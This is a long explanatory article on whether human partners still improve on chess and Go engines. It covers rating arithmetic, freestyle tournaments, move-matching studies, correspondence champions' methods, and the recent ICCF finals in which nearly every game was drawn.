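# Do humans still add value alongside chess and Go engines?

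## Engines, ratings and the jobs left for a human partner

A chess or Go engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. In chess, engines overtook the best human players between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and 2005, the year of the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. In Go, engines overtook them in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation. Few people now dispute that an engine playing alone beats a person playing alone. A person can also team up with one or more engines and make the final choice of each move, a partnership players call a centaur. It remains an open question whether a centaur still plays better than its engines would alone, and whether a person much weaker than two engines can usefully choose between them when they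 disagree.

A chess player wins by checkmate, attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. Many games end in a draw because neither side can force mate or the same position keeps recurring. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a connected group is removed when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White moves second and receives a few points in compensation, normally including a half point to prevent ties.

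### What an evaluation means

Chess engines traditionally evaluate positions in pawns, so +1.0 once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the number to game results. In Stockfish, a free engine among the strongest in the world, +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal winning chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. The developers fitted this scale to games that Stockfish played against itself at about a minute per side, so it describes games between equally strong engines, not games between people.

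Other engines evaluate positions by expected result. AlphaZero's network was trained to predict the outcome of a game on a scale from -1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. According to seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, an S-shaped (logistic) curve relates this quantity to pawn values, and programmers can stretch or squeeze an engine's published evaluations as long as the order of the moves stays the same. So if one engine gives its move +0.6 and another gives a different move +0.4, readers can't tell from the numbers alone which move is better.

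Go engines usually report a winning probability, and some, such as the open-source KataGo, also estimate the lead in points of territory. A ten-point lead early in a complicated fight may mean a much lower winning probability than a half-point lead with every border settled, which is a certain win.

The present generation of engines largely descends from AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave one learning method only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The program played itself, starting with random moves, and after each game the training adjusted a neural network to predict the winner and the moves its own search had preferred. It passed Stockfish after four hours of training on several thousand specialised processors. Earlier chess programs had relied on evaluation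 rules that grandmasters helped to write. For Go, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, nobody had written successful rules of thumb, so the knowledge had to come from learning.

### Ratings, and what draws do to them

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player stands D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

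E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is -0.25 and 10^(-0.25) is 0.562, so E = 1/1.562 = 0.64, and the stronger player expects 64 points from 100 games. For a gap of 800 points, the exponent is -2 and E = 1/1.01 = 0.99. The weaker player then expects about one point from 100 games, for example from two draws and 98 losses. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older text from the international chess federation, FIDE, calls the formula a close approximation to the tables that the federation uses. Those tables, in the regulations of FIDE (2023), also give 0.64 for a gap of 100, but they round the stronger player's expectation up to 1.0 when the gap exceeds 735.

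A gap of roughly that size separates people from engines. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts engines at a level of 3600, some 720 points above the highest rating any person has reached. That figure is uncertain because engines and people play in separate pools. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to place their program on the human scale, because somebody would first have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it. In the comments under his article, Friedel passes on one expert's guess that a world champion with unlimited time might draw one game in ten, which under the rating formula would mean a gap of only about 510 points. The difference hardly matters for partnership, since the engine would be overwhelmingly stronger in either case.

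Differences between engines are harder to measure because of draws. AlphaZero's published match against Stockfish ended with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a score of 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of just 100 Elo. In Go, where draws do not occur, AlphaZero beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo. The two leads differ by only 30 points, even though AlphaZero lost 40 games in the Go match and none in the chess match. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go.

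Draws compress rating differences because each side gets half a point, whichever played better. If a share d of the games are draws, even a side that never loses cannot score more than 1 - d/2. With 90% draws, the maximum score is 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. With 98% draws, it is 0.51, or 7 points. According to the Stockfish developers, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially at longer time controls. They give 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as an example of a convincing victory with a small rating difference. The Elo formula puts that difference at about 60 points.

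As a result, the human partner in a centaur team may improve the engine's play and gain almost nothing on the rating scale, or slightly damage it and still not lose a game. Engine developers get round the problem by starting games from deliberately lopsided positions and playing tens of thousands of them, but no person can play that many slow games.

### Proposing, directing, refereeing

"Working with an engine" covers at least three jobs, and they call for different skills.

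The most obvious job for a human partner is to propose moves. The person thinks of a plan or a candidate move, and the engine checks it for tactical mistakes. Kasparov had this division of labour in mind when he launched what he called advanced chess in 1998, with a match in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that the machine handled calculation, which left the players free to concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4-0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, he reports, but the match with computers finished 3-3. He concluded that the engine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games is a small sample, and because the match compared two human-computer teams with each other, it could not show whether either man was improving on his software.

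A director leaves the individual moves to the engines and decides which openings, lines and plans they examine, and for how long. For example, a director might leave a computer running overnight on one variation because the other looks like a dead end. This takes knowledge of chess and of how the particular program behaves.

Here, a referee chooses between moves that different engines propose. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer's Dreihirn, or "triple brain", experiment, which isolated this job. Two commercial chess computers, a Mephisto II and a Mephisto III, each proposed a move. If they agreed, Althöfer had to play the move. If they differed, he had to pick one of the two. He also did a little of the director's job by letting the machines run longer in tactically difficult positions.

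One of the games Althöfer published, a loss to a club player, shows what the referee's job involves. White made 33 moves, and Althöfer had to choose between the two computers' proposals on the 21 where they disagreed. At move 28 he chose a knight move over a queen move and overlooked a queen sacrifice that led to mate; he thought afterwards that the queen move would have left the position unclear. That was a refereeing error, because one of the computers had proposed the better move. Three moves earlier, White could have won outright with a quiet rook move, but neither computer proposed it, so Althöfer could have played it only if he had been allowed to propose moves himself.

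### Synergy and its three baselines

The team in that experiment won 7 games and lost 13. A forum post by Whittington, in *AEGON NEWS*, lists Althöfer's later results with approximate ratings. In 1985 the two programs were rated about 1500 and the team performed at 1720. As referee, Althöfer had apparently added more than 200 points to the programs' strength, but his own rating was between 1900 and 1950, so he would have done better playing alone. In 1992, with programs rated 2230 and 2260, the team reached 2500, well above the programs and even further above Althöfer. The samples are small (with 20 drawless games at that score, the standard error for 1985 is about 80 points), but only the 1992 result is evidence of synergy.

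Synergy means that a team scores higher than its best member would score alone. Augmentation is the weaker claim that a person does better with the machine than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, drew this distinction for experiments on people working with AI, and Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, apply it to chess. With P for performance, H for the human and A for the engine:

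augmentation = P(H+A) - P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) - max{P(H), P(A)}

An invented example shows how a centaur can do much better than the person alone but worse than the engine alone. Suppose a test has 100 positions, each with one correct move. The person alone finds 60 of them and the engine alone finds 90. Working as a centaur, the person accepts the engine's choice 88 times and overrules it 12 times. Three of those changes correct an engine mistake, seven replace a correct move with a wrong one, and two replace one mistake with another. The team therefore finds 90 + 3 - 7 = 86 correct moves, 26 more than the person alone and 4 fewer than the engine alone. The person has enough skill to correct three of the engine's ten errors, but most of a strong engine's moves are already correct, so overruling it has many more chances to do harm than good.

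A test of synergy therefore has to measure the human alone, the engine alone and the team. Without the engine's result, any player who copies good moves will seem to be contributing to the team, and without the human's, the 1985 Dreihirn looks like a success. Humans are now so much weaker than engines that, in practice, it is enough to compare the team with the engine. But the engine must have the same computers and time as the team, or the benefit of extra computing will be mistaken for human skill. Such tests are scarce. Ciancarini and Pareschi catalogued 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026, and only seven of them evaluated synergy at all.

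There is more data outside games, and it is discouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of the two members, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams outperformed their better member by 0.46 when that was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In one study they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

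An automated update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. It again finds that people working with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (0.35). Only 171 of its 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of the task, though that finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those experiments.

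Engines are clearly stronger than humans at chess and Go, so by default we should expect a human partner to lower the score. But the participants in these experiments included crowdworkers, students and doctors, and the results may not apply to a correspondence player who has spent twenty years learning how particular engines play.

### Three views

Most of the direct evidence comes from freestyle and correspondence chess. In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, from engines or other people, within an ordinary time limit. (Organisers now also use the name for a different game, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions.) In correspondence chess, a game lasts months, players have days for each move, and the world federation, the ICCF, allows engines.

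People who have looked at this evidence hold broadly three views. The first is that human judgement makes an engine stronger, because people understand long-term plans that a search does not reach. Kasparov described the early freestyle events in those terms. The second is that this used to be true, but once the engine is better at every decision, a person can only leave its moves alone or make them worse. The third is that people can no longer help by picking moves, but they can still win points by choosing, configuring and directing engines, and those who do this well need not be strong chess players. Kasparov gave an early argument for this view too, when he credited the amateurs who won a 2005 freestyle tournament with a better process than their grandmaster rivals.

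## The case that a human makes an engine stronger

This view rests on the observation that people and engines make different mistakes. An engine rarely overlooks a tactic but looks only a limited number of moves ahead, while a person often overlooks tactics but can form a plan that takes thirty moves to carry out. If each makes up for the other's weakness, a centaur (a human playing with an engine) should beat its own engine playing alone. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) called a grandmaster with a computer "the most powerful chess playing entity on the planet".

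In the first advanced chess match, at León in 1998, Kasparov and Topalov each had an hour per game, the engine Fritz 5 and, for two of the six games, a database of earlier games. León held such matches until 2002, and Viswanathan Anand won three years in a row before losing to Vladimir Kramnik. Anand and Kramnik met again with computers in Moscow in 2007 and drew both games. According to *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008), both said afterwards that they could not have played at that level without the machines, which describes augmentation. But Anand also said that in rapid chess it was quite difficult to improve on the computer's moves, which is a doubt about synergy.

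### Centaurs and engines in the same tournaments

In freestyle tournaments, centaurs and unaided engines competed against each other. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi paid for eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele* (CSS) organised them on an internet chess server. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any computers they could get. Most events had a main tournament of eight or nine rounds, which paired entrants with similar scores. The best eight or ten then played a final. Each side usually had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds a move. Prize funds of $16,000 to $20,000 attracted grandmasters, correspondence players, programmers and hobbyists.

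By the eighth event, the organisers considered the question settled. ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008) told newcomers that man and machine together had turned out "considerably stronger than pure engines". The placings give this some support, but less than the wording suggests.

| Event | Winner | How engines playing alone did |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | ZackS | One reached the last eight and lost there |
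| Second, spring 2006 | Zor_champ | First in the main event; four of the eight finalists; third in the final |
| Third, summer 2006 | Rajlich | About 30 entered; three reached the tie-breaks, none the final |
| Fifth, March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Two qualified for the final, then switched to centaur play |
| Sixth, June 2007 | Rajlich | First in the main event; five of the ten finalists; Mission Control sixth in the final |

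The human side did best in the first event. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a special-purpose chess machine from Abu Dhabi, did not reach the quarter-finals, partly because of operating errors and program faults. The only unaided engine in the last eight lost to a grandmaster, Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer.

A year later, ChessBase reported, Varkey let Rybka, then a new engine, play by itself and scored 7.5 out of 8 in the main event, while most of the 30 titleholders failed to qualify. The final came closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in the series. Vasik Rajlich, the International Master who wrote Rybka, played together with his program and came second, while Rybka playing unassisted came third. First place went to a team that relied on Hydra (Nickel, 2006, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*),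 and it is unclear how much its human owner added.

After this the organisers lengthened the games from 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, explicitly to give the human partners a more constructive role. About three in ten entrants in the third event were unaided engines, so two or three of the eight finalists would be expected to be engines if they were as good as the other entrants, but none was. Nickel (2006), in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, nevertheless thought a different outcome "equally possible". He was more confident about the final. In *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006), he credited the winners' success to "brilliant positional ideas produced by the human players" and not to hardware.

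The sixth event at first seems to count against human partners. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, as did half of the ten qualifiers. That is the share one would expect if the human partners made no difference. An unaided Rybka on 32 processors, entered as Mission Control, came first.

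In the final, Mission Control dropped to sixth with 4 points from 9 games. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes the top four entrants as centaurs. Dennis Breder, an International Master who tied for second, hardly fits that description, because he played only two of his nine games as a centaur and drew both. He scored 4.5 points in the other seven, including a win on time in a drawish position. Nickel suggested that a strong opening book (a stored set of prepared moves) helped Breder succeed. An engine also led Nickel's rating list after the event, with Varkey's entry at 2754 after 15 games and Rajlich's team second at 2740 after 62.

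Engines did better in the open main events than in the finals, and preparation probably explains much of this. In a final, people knew their opponents in advance and could look for openings that a particular engine handled badly. Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, thought this was why both engine-only qualifiers for the fifth final switched to centaur play. If so, much of what the human added came before the game.

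From the seventh event on, the organisers required people to enter every move by hand, partly because automatic play had caused so many crashes. No engines played unattended in the last two events, so we can learn little about synergy from them. Teams also never had to use equally powerful computers. All of the first seven champions had strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines, but only three had an International Master or grandmaster on the team.

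In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, 30 invited entrants all played one another and could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 53.5 to 42.5, or 56%.

The centaurs also had White, which moves first and scores better, in 54 of the 96 games. Averaging their scores with each colour gives about 54%, or a lead of about 30 Elo points, with a standard error of about 20. This small lead may be due to luck. Against one privately developed engine running on 16 or 20 processor cores, the centaurs only broke even, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening.

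Nickel was hardly neutral, since he helped run the PAL/CSS events, played in them and directed the 2014 tournament. But he reported how humans hurt their teams as well as how they helped. They spent time operating the software while an unaided engine kept calculating, and they misread the software's output. In the third final, a strong correspondence player lost an equal position because his mouse slipped.

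### Comparing moves instead of results

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, avoided the problem of draws by looking at the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse games to a nominal depth of 19 plies (moves by one side). It compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. About half of the engine performances came from computer tournaments and the rest from long matches run by the engine-testing group CEGT.

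Regan ranked the performances by the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice and by average error, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the move played than its own choice. He also ranked them by the same error scaled to how lopsided the position was, because players make larger errors when they are well ahead or behind. He left out positions in which one side was ahead by more than three pawns.

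The freestyle teams were far ahead on move-matching, with 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were equal in size, so an even split would have given them 50 of the top 100. They fell just short of an even share on the two error measures. Regan attributed this to the CEGT matches, in which the engines made smaller errors than in any other computer events of the period. Those matches allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, much more than most freestyle games, so some of the engines' accuracy may have come from the extra time.

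Regan's 2010 version of the study used Rybka 3 to judge the moves. Many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka, which might have made their moves more likely to match Rybka 3's. The later version avoided this problem by using Stockfish 4, which in 2008 existed only as an ancestor called Glaurung. Freestyle teams still led in move-matching, so their lead is hard to attribute to similarities between Rybka versions.

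It is not clear that the humans caused the lead. Many teams ran several engines on several computers, and a move that different engines agree on is more likely to be Stockfish's choice. A program that took a vote among the same engines might have matched Stockfish just as often. If the teams found the best move more often but their average error was no lower, their other moves must have had larger errors on average. That would fit people who usually followed or improved on the engines but occasionally overruled them badly. Regan's analysis also gave Stockfish at most about 20 seconds a move in most cases, much less than the players had. He argued that a weaker judge can still compare groups of stronger players, as long as its own errors do not favour either group.

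### Nickel against Hydra

The most striking result came in 2005, when Nickel, using ordinary chess programs, played Hydra by correspondence. He won two games against an older version in a six-month match. A third game, against the 32-processor version, lasted five months and ended in a draw in December. In June of that year, the same version had beaten Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½.

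Hydra examined roughly 150 million positions a second and searched about 18 plies deep, so Nickel can't have won because his computer was faster. His result is good evidence that in 2005 a skilled centaur could beat one of the strongest machines in the world at this pace. It is weaker evidence that Nickel himself made the difference, because three games is very few and nobody let his programs play Hydra for the same number of months without him.

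### Plans beyond the horizon

Correspondence players say they improve on their engines by judging consequences beyond the search horizon, the depth at which an engine stops calculating. The number of possible continuations multiplies with each ply, so even a much faster computer searches only slightly deeper. A person can tell without calculating every continuation that, for example, a bishop stuck behind its own pawns will be a handicap thirty moves later.

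Kosyrev's quarter-final win in 2005 looks like a case of this. On move 17 the engine advanced a pawn and left two of its central pawns fixed on dark squares, blocking its dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until the bad bishop mattered, and won on move 47. ChessBase wondered whether he had foreseen the ending at move 17, and said no computer could plan that far ahead.

A person can also extend the search by choosing where it starts. If the person plays six plies forward on the analysis board before the engine searches 20 plies, the search reaches 26 plies from the original position. The gain depends on choosing the right six plies, because the engine no longer checks the alternatives to them.

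Mission Control's first loss in the sixth final shows how this worked. Its opponent, Nick Carlin, steered the game into a sharp, heavily analysed opening and left the engine's prepared moves on move 21. On move 24, after a short analysis with his own computer, he played a quiet bishop move that relied on giving up a rook for a knight six moves later, followed by an attack that Black could not stop. According to Nickel, the sacrifice was beyond Mission Control's search horizon at move 24 and came within it two or three moves later, when Mission Control resigned. Its 32 processors had searched about 21 plies on average in the main event. But the weakness lay partly in its preparation, since later in the same final it varied on move 17 of this opening and drew.

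In the 2014 tournament a centaur failed to extend the search in this way. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check on move 34 but exchanged into a drawn ending, because several engines had given the check a low value or 0.00. When Nickel tested the position, Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. After he played the check and the next three plies, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in about half a minute. A human partner could therefore have helped here, but Nickel thought Günes had trusted the engines too much to do so.

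### Edwards: a rook move and a long walk

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd World Correspondence Championship, gives the clearest examples of planning past the horizon. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas that reached a position from a well-known opening book. Both the book and the engines of the time recommended castling on move 21, because White would come out a pawn ahead. But according to Edwards, the resulting ending, with queens and opposite-coloured bishops, was completely drawn. In such endings neither bishop can attack the squares the other controls, and here Black could stop the extra pawn by blocking the dark squares.

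He played 21.Rb5 instead, offering an exchange of rooks. This led to a different ending, again with bishops of opposite colours but with rooks in place of queens. He judged that White would win it, and he won on move 77. Edwards calls the correct evaluation "well outside the horizon of the engines" but within that of a hard-working person.

His second example, a 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, does not fit the explanation so well. Edwards found a new bishop move, 12.Bd3, that appears to lose a piece. In his main line the refutation, a bishop capture on h7, comes on move 16, only nine plies into the variation. Stockfish had reached a depth of 35 in three minutes in Nickel's tests three years earlier, so limited depth alone can hardly explain why engines would miss that capture, even if its consequences took longer to work out. More probably, engines searched the line very little because it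 looked bad early on, and nobody had directed them to search it further. Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and played something else. In this game Edwards seems to have contributed the idea of examining the move, and a computer confirmed that it worked.

The game with Sergey Osipov, from the 2020 world final, is a much purer test of planning. Edwards chose an opening with a fixed pawn structure, which let him manoeuvre for a long time without giving Black a chance to attack. He planned to induce Black to advance the b-pawn all the way to b3, and then to double his own rooks on the other side of the board and break through. The first step, getting Black to advance the neighbouring a-pawn, took two moves. Then, from move 34 until Black played ...b5 on move 71, neither side moved a pawn or captured anything.

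That is about 75 plies of manoeuvring for one square, well beyond the depths in Nickel's tests. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so Edwards had about a dozen moves to spare. He believed he could force the pawn one square further, to b4, but not within 50 moves. He tried another approach, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

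Edwards pursued a plan that no engine of the time could have calculated from start to finish. It is harder to tell whether the plan was good. He thought it would overwhelm Black, but the fifty-move rule stopped him before he could complete it, and Osipov held the position. The rule also limits the value of such long-range planning in general, because the longer a plan goes without a pawn move or capture, the more likely it is to reach the limit.

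### Ljubičić: steering the engine

Leonardo Ljubičić, a Croatian business manager, won the 28th world championship with four wins, twelve draws and no losses (The Washington Times, 2016). He was rated only about 2200 in ordinary chess. When Fischer (2016), in *Better than an engine*, asked him what he could do that engines could not, he said he could choose a suitable opening and steer the engine towards or away from certain types of position. He thought engines still misjudged positions, and that a patient player with good general chess knowledge could give them more good ideas than the opponent did.

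Ljubičić relied on Rybka for years before switching to Stockfish, and he advised against changing engines often. He said a player who knows one engine well learns which positions it plays badly, while someone who keeps switching ends up choosing between moves from several engines rated above 3300 without understanding how the moves differ. He also recommended watching the search as it runs instead of coming back hours later for the result. Engines discard most moves early to search the rest more deeply, so he often used a command that makes the program look at its next-best move.

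His win against Zdeněk Straka illustrates these methods. Ljubičić studied Straka's earlier games and found an opening position that was likely to occur and difficult for some engines to judge. When he played his first move, he was already aiming for the position after his 21st. He had not analysed it fully, but White's pieces were active and Black's were cramped. On move 30 the engines suggested a rook move, but he noticed that White's evaluation did not improve as the search went deeper. He took this as a sign that he needed a different approach, so he brought his king into play and later gave up a pawn to keep it active.

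After that the engine took over. Ljubičić spent many sleepless nights looking for a clear win without finding one. He credits the engine's "ruthless calculation" with gradually exhausting Black's options. His account is persuasive because he gives the engine so much of the credit. Part of what he describes could, in principle, have been automated, because a program can check whether an evaluation stops improving with depth and then spend more time on other moves.

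Neither Ljubičić nor Edwards compared his play with that of an engine left to run for the same weeks on the same computer. An engine that rated the king move poorly after an hour might have chosen it after three days. Their opponents also had engines, so a win shows only that one centaur beat another, possibly because the loser interfered more or had less computing power. Published games are also a biased sample, because champions remember the moves on which they overruled the engine and won, and have less reason to write about the times when doing so lost them half a point.

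### The engines have changed since

All of the freestyle evidence and most of the correspondence games predate strong neural evaluation, which lets an engine detect some long-term advantages without searching ahead to the moves where they take effect. One of Hydra's designers rated it somewhat over 3000. In 2016 Ljubičić spoke of engines above 3300, and Friedel puts today's at 3600. These ratings are only roughly comparable, but taken at face value, a 600-point gap means that today's engine would score about 97% against Hydra. A person who could improve on Hydra's moves in 2005 may therefore be unable to improve on a current engine's.

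Some strong players underestimated how quickly this would happen. Wolff Morrow, then the ninth-rated correspondence player in the United States, told Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that copying an engine's moves could earn a decent rating but would not take anyone to the top. He reached his rating on a computer he had used since 2008, which is some evidence against the idea that hardware decides everything. But he also predicted that engines like Leela, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's ideas, would not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards named Leela as one of the two engines that had changed correspondence chess. Morrow was also sure that AlphaZero would not beat him in a centaur game. He may well have been right, but he only needed a draw to avoid losing, and his engine might have drawn without him.

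Edwards himself no longer makes the strong claim. He writes that "everything has changed", and that when he checked his old correspondence games with neural engines, almost all of them contained serious errors. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he warns players against favourite openings that an engine rates as inferior, and advises them to use White to reach fixed pawn structures with room for long manoeuvres, even when the evaluation is 0.00. He calls this approach perhaps the main hope humans have left, and his example is the drawn game with Osipov.

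## The case that the human now adds nothing

The best evidence that human partners now add nothing comes from the correspondence world championship, the title Edwards won. A final normally has 17 players, who each play one another once, for a total of 136 games. About a quarter of the games in the final that began in 2009 had a winner, but in the final that ended in 2025, nobody seems to have won a game by outplaying an opponent.

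| Final | Play began | Winning score | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | June 2009 | 11 out of 16 | 101 | 35 (3 by default) |
| 29th | June 2015 | 9½ out of 16 | 123 | 13 |
| 33rd | November 2022 | 8½ out of 16, shared by ten players | 126 | 10 (all after one player's death) |
| 34th | December 2024 | Not finished | All games finished by August 2026 | 0 |

The counts for the two older finals come from the results tables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. Marjan Šemrl of Slovenia won the 24th with six wins and ten draws. Aleksandr Dronov of Russia won the 29th with only three wins.

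Dronov's own record shows the same decline. Marignon, in *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, gives his score as 11½ out of 16 in the 22nd final and 9½ in both the 27th and the 29th. Under the Elo formula, a player rated about 160 points above the average opponent would be expected to score 11½, and one about 65 points above would be expected to score 9½. He still finished first each time, so he had hardly fallen behind his rivals. His two later titles, each won with three wins and no losses, also suggest that skill still had some effect as late as 2018. But it already showed in few of the results. The standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* include at least five players who drew all 16 of their games.

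By the 32nd final, which began in 2020, two wins were enough to take the title. Edwards admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he had "considerable fortune", since one of his two wins came from a clerical error. A commenter in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* noticed that nobody except Steffen Bock, who came last, had won or lost more than two games. The commenter ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so Bock probably didn't lose those games because of his moves.

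Stronger fields don't explain the trend. ICCF puts tournaments in categories by the players' average rating, and the 24th final was in category 12. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that the last three finals reached only categories 11 and 12.

### How ten players won the 33rd final

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. The federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten decisive games to Dronov's sudden death. The ten players who shared the title drew every game except the one against him.

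Other records are consistent with this. A year into the event, Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, counted 55 draws. Dronov died on 7 December 2023, and before the end of the month the same thread listed nine wins. Marignon wrote that Dronov had drawn six of his 16 games when he died, which leaves ten unfinished, one for each of the ten champions. ICCF's page for Dronov's game with Gilles Terreaux, who is not one of the champions, shows a draw after 43 moves.

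The ICCF page for Dronov's game with Olaf Hesse, one of the ten champions, records a win for Hesse, who had White. The moves stop after Hesse's 47th, to which Dronov never replied.

The champions therefore finished with 15 draws and one win by forfeit, for 8½ points. The six other surviving players drew all 16 of their games, for 8 points, and missed the title only because they had already completed their games with Dronov.

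Ten games were forfeited, and the other 126 were all drawn. If the games were independent, a true win rate above about 2.4% would be unlikely to produce this result. Some of the games were barely contested. For example, two of the future champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, repeated moves and agreed to a draw on move 15.

Tansel Turgut won five games in the 24th final and came third on tie-break. He became joint world champion in the 33rd, though his only win was the forfeited game against Dronov.

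The 34th final looks the same so far. In August 2026, Tani reported in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". The 15 players play 105 games in total, so that is about 57 draws. Short games end first and are more likely to be draws, so this is weaker evidence than a completed tournament, although the slower games in the 33rd final also ended in draws.

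The final had only 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. Tani proposed postponing the next final for fear of the same shortage. However, entries for the preliminary rounds rose by nearly 23% in 2026, so correspondence chess as a whole has not collapsed.

### Why the mistakes disappeared

A player can win a game of chess only if the opponent makes a mistake, and correspondence players used to make many. Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. As late as 1996, when commercial engines were too weak to matter much, Edwards scored nine more wins than losses in a North American event. He gives several reasons why such scores are now impossible.

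Most players can now afford a powerful desktop computer. According to the opening post in Uski's thread, Turgut had a machine that could run 256 threads of calculation at once. If so, he got the same result as nine other people despite the extra power.

Chess players now have access to the same opening knowledge. A player can look up every published game by an opponent or in a given variation. ChessBase runs one service that collects analysis from its users' computers and another that records the moves they play. A Chinese database gives neural engines' evaluations of opening moves. Edwards once beat Carlos Cruzado Duenas with a rook move missing from a standard opening book. Today an opponent can check such a position against years of other people's computer analysis before the game begins.

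In the endgame, players use tablebases, which are files giving the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including kings and pawns. An engine that reaches such a position in its search can look up the result instead of estimating it. This makes it much easier to avoid trading pieces into a lost ending, which was once a common mistake. In the 29th final, players could already claim a result from the six-piece tables.

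The last change was in the engines. Edwards stresses the arrival of neural evaluation, in Leela and, through a small network called NNUE, in Stockfish. But neural evaluation cannot explain the whole decline in wins. Wins in the finals fell from 35 in the event that began in 2009 to 13 in the one that began in 2015, which was well under way before AlphaZero appeared. Faster computers, better conventional engines and shared openings must have caused most of that drop. Neural evaluation later removed many of the remaining mistakes.

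When both players use engines, differences in the players' skill barely affect the score. In an ICCF preliminary group that finished in 2025, six players with ratings from 1938 to 2410 all drew with one another. Under the Elo formula, the highest-rated of the six should have scored about 3.8 points in his five games against the others, but he scored 2.5. The seventh player, rated 1525, lost all six of his games, so he may not have been using an engine.

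The pattern was even more regular in a German anniversary event recorded in ICCF's *75yearsBdF /SF 2*, where at least eleven players tied for first place. Each beat the same opponent, who had apparently run out of time, and drew every other game.

A German tournament that began in September 2025 uses Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so that players cannot rely on stored openings. The organisers evidently still thought that every game in a group might be drawn, because according to the tournament's ICCF page, nobody qualifies for the final from such a group.

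### Do the draws hide skill?

The results show that one centaur can no longer beat another, but not whether a centaur is better than an engine, because no engine entered these finals without a human partner. Every finalist may improve on the engine by about the same amount, or some may find better moves than others but still draw their games.

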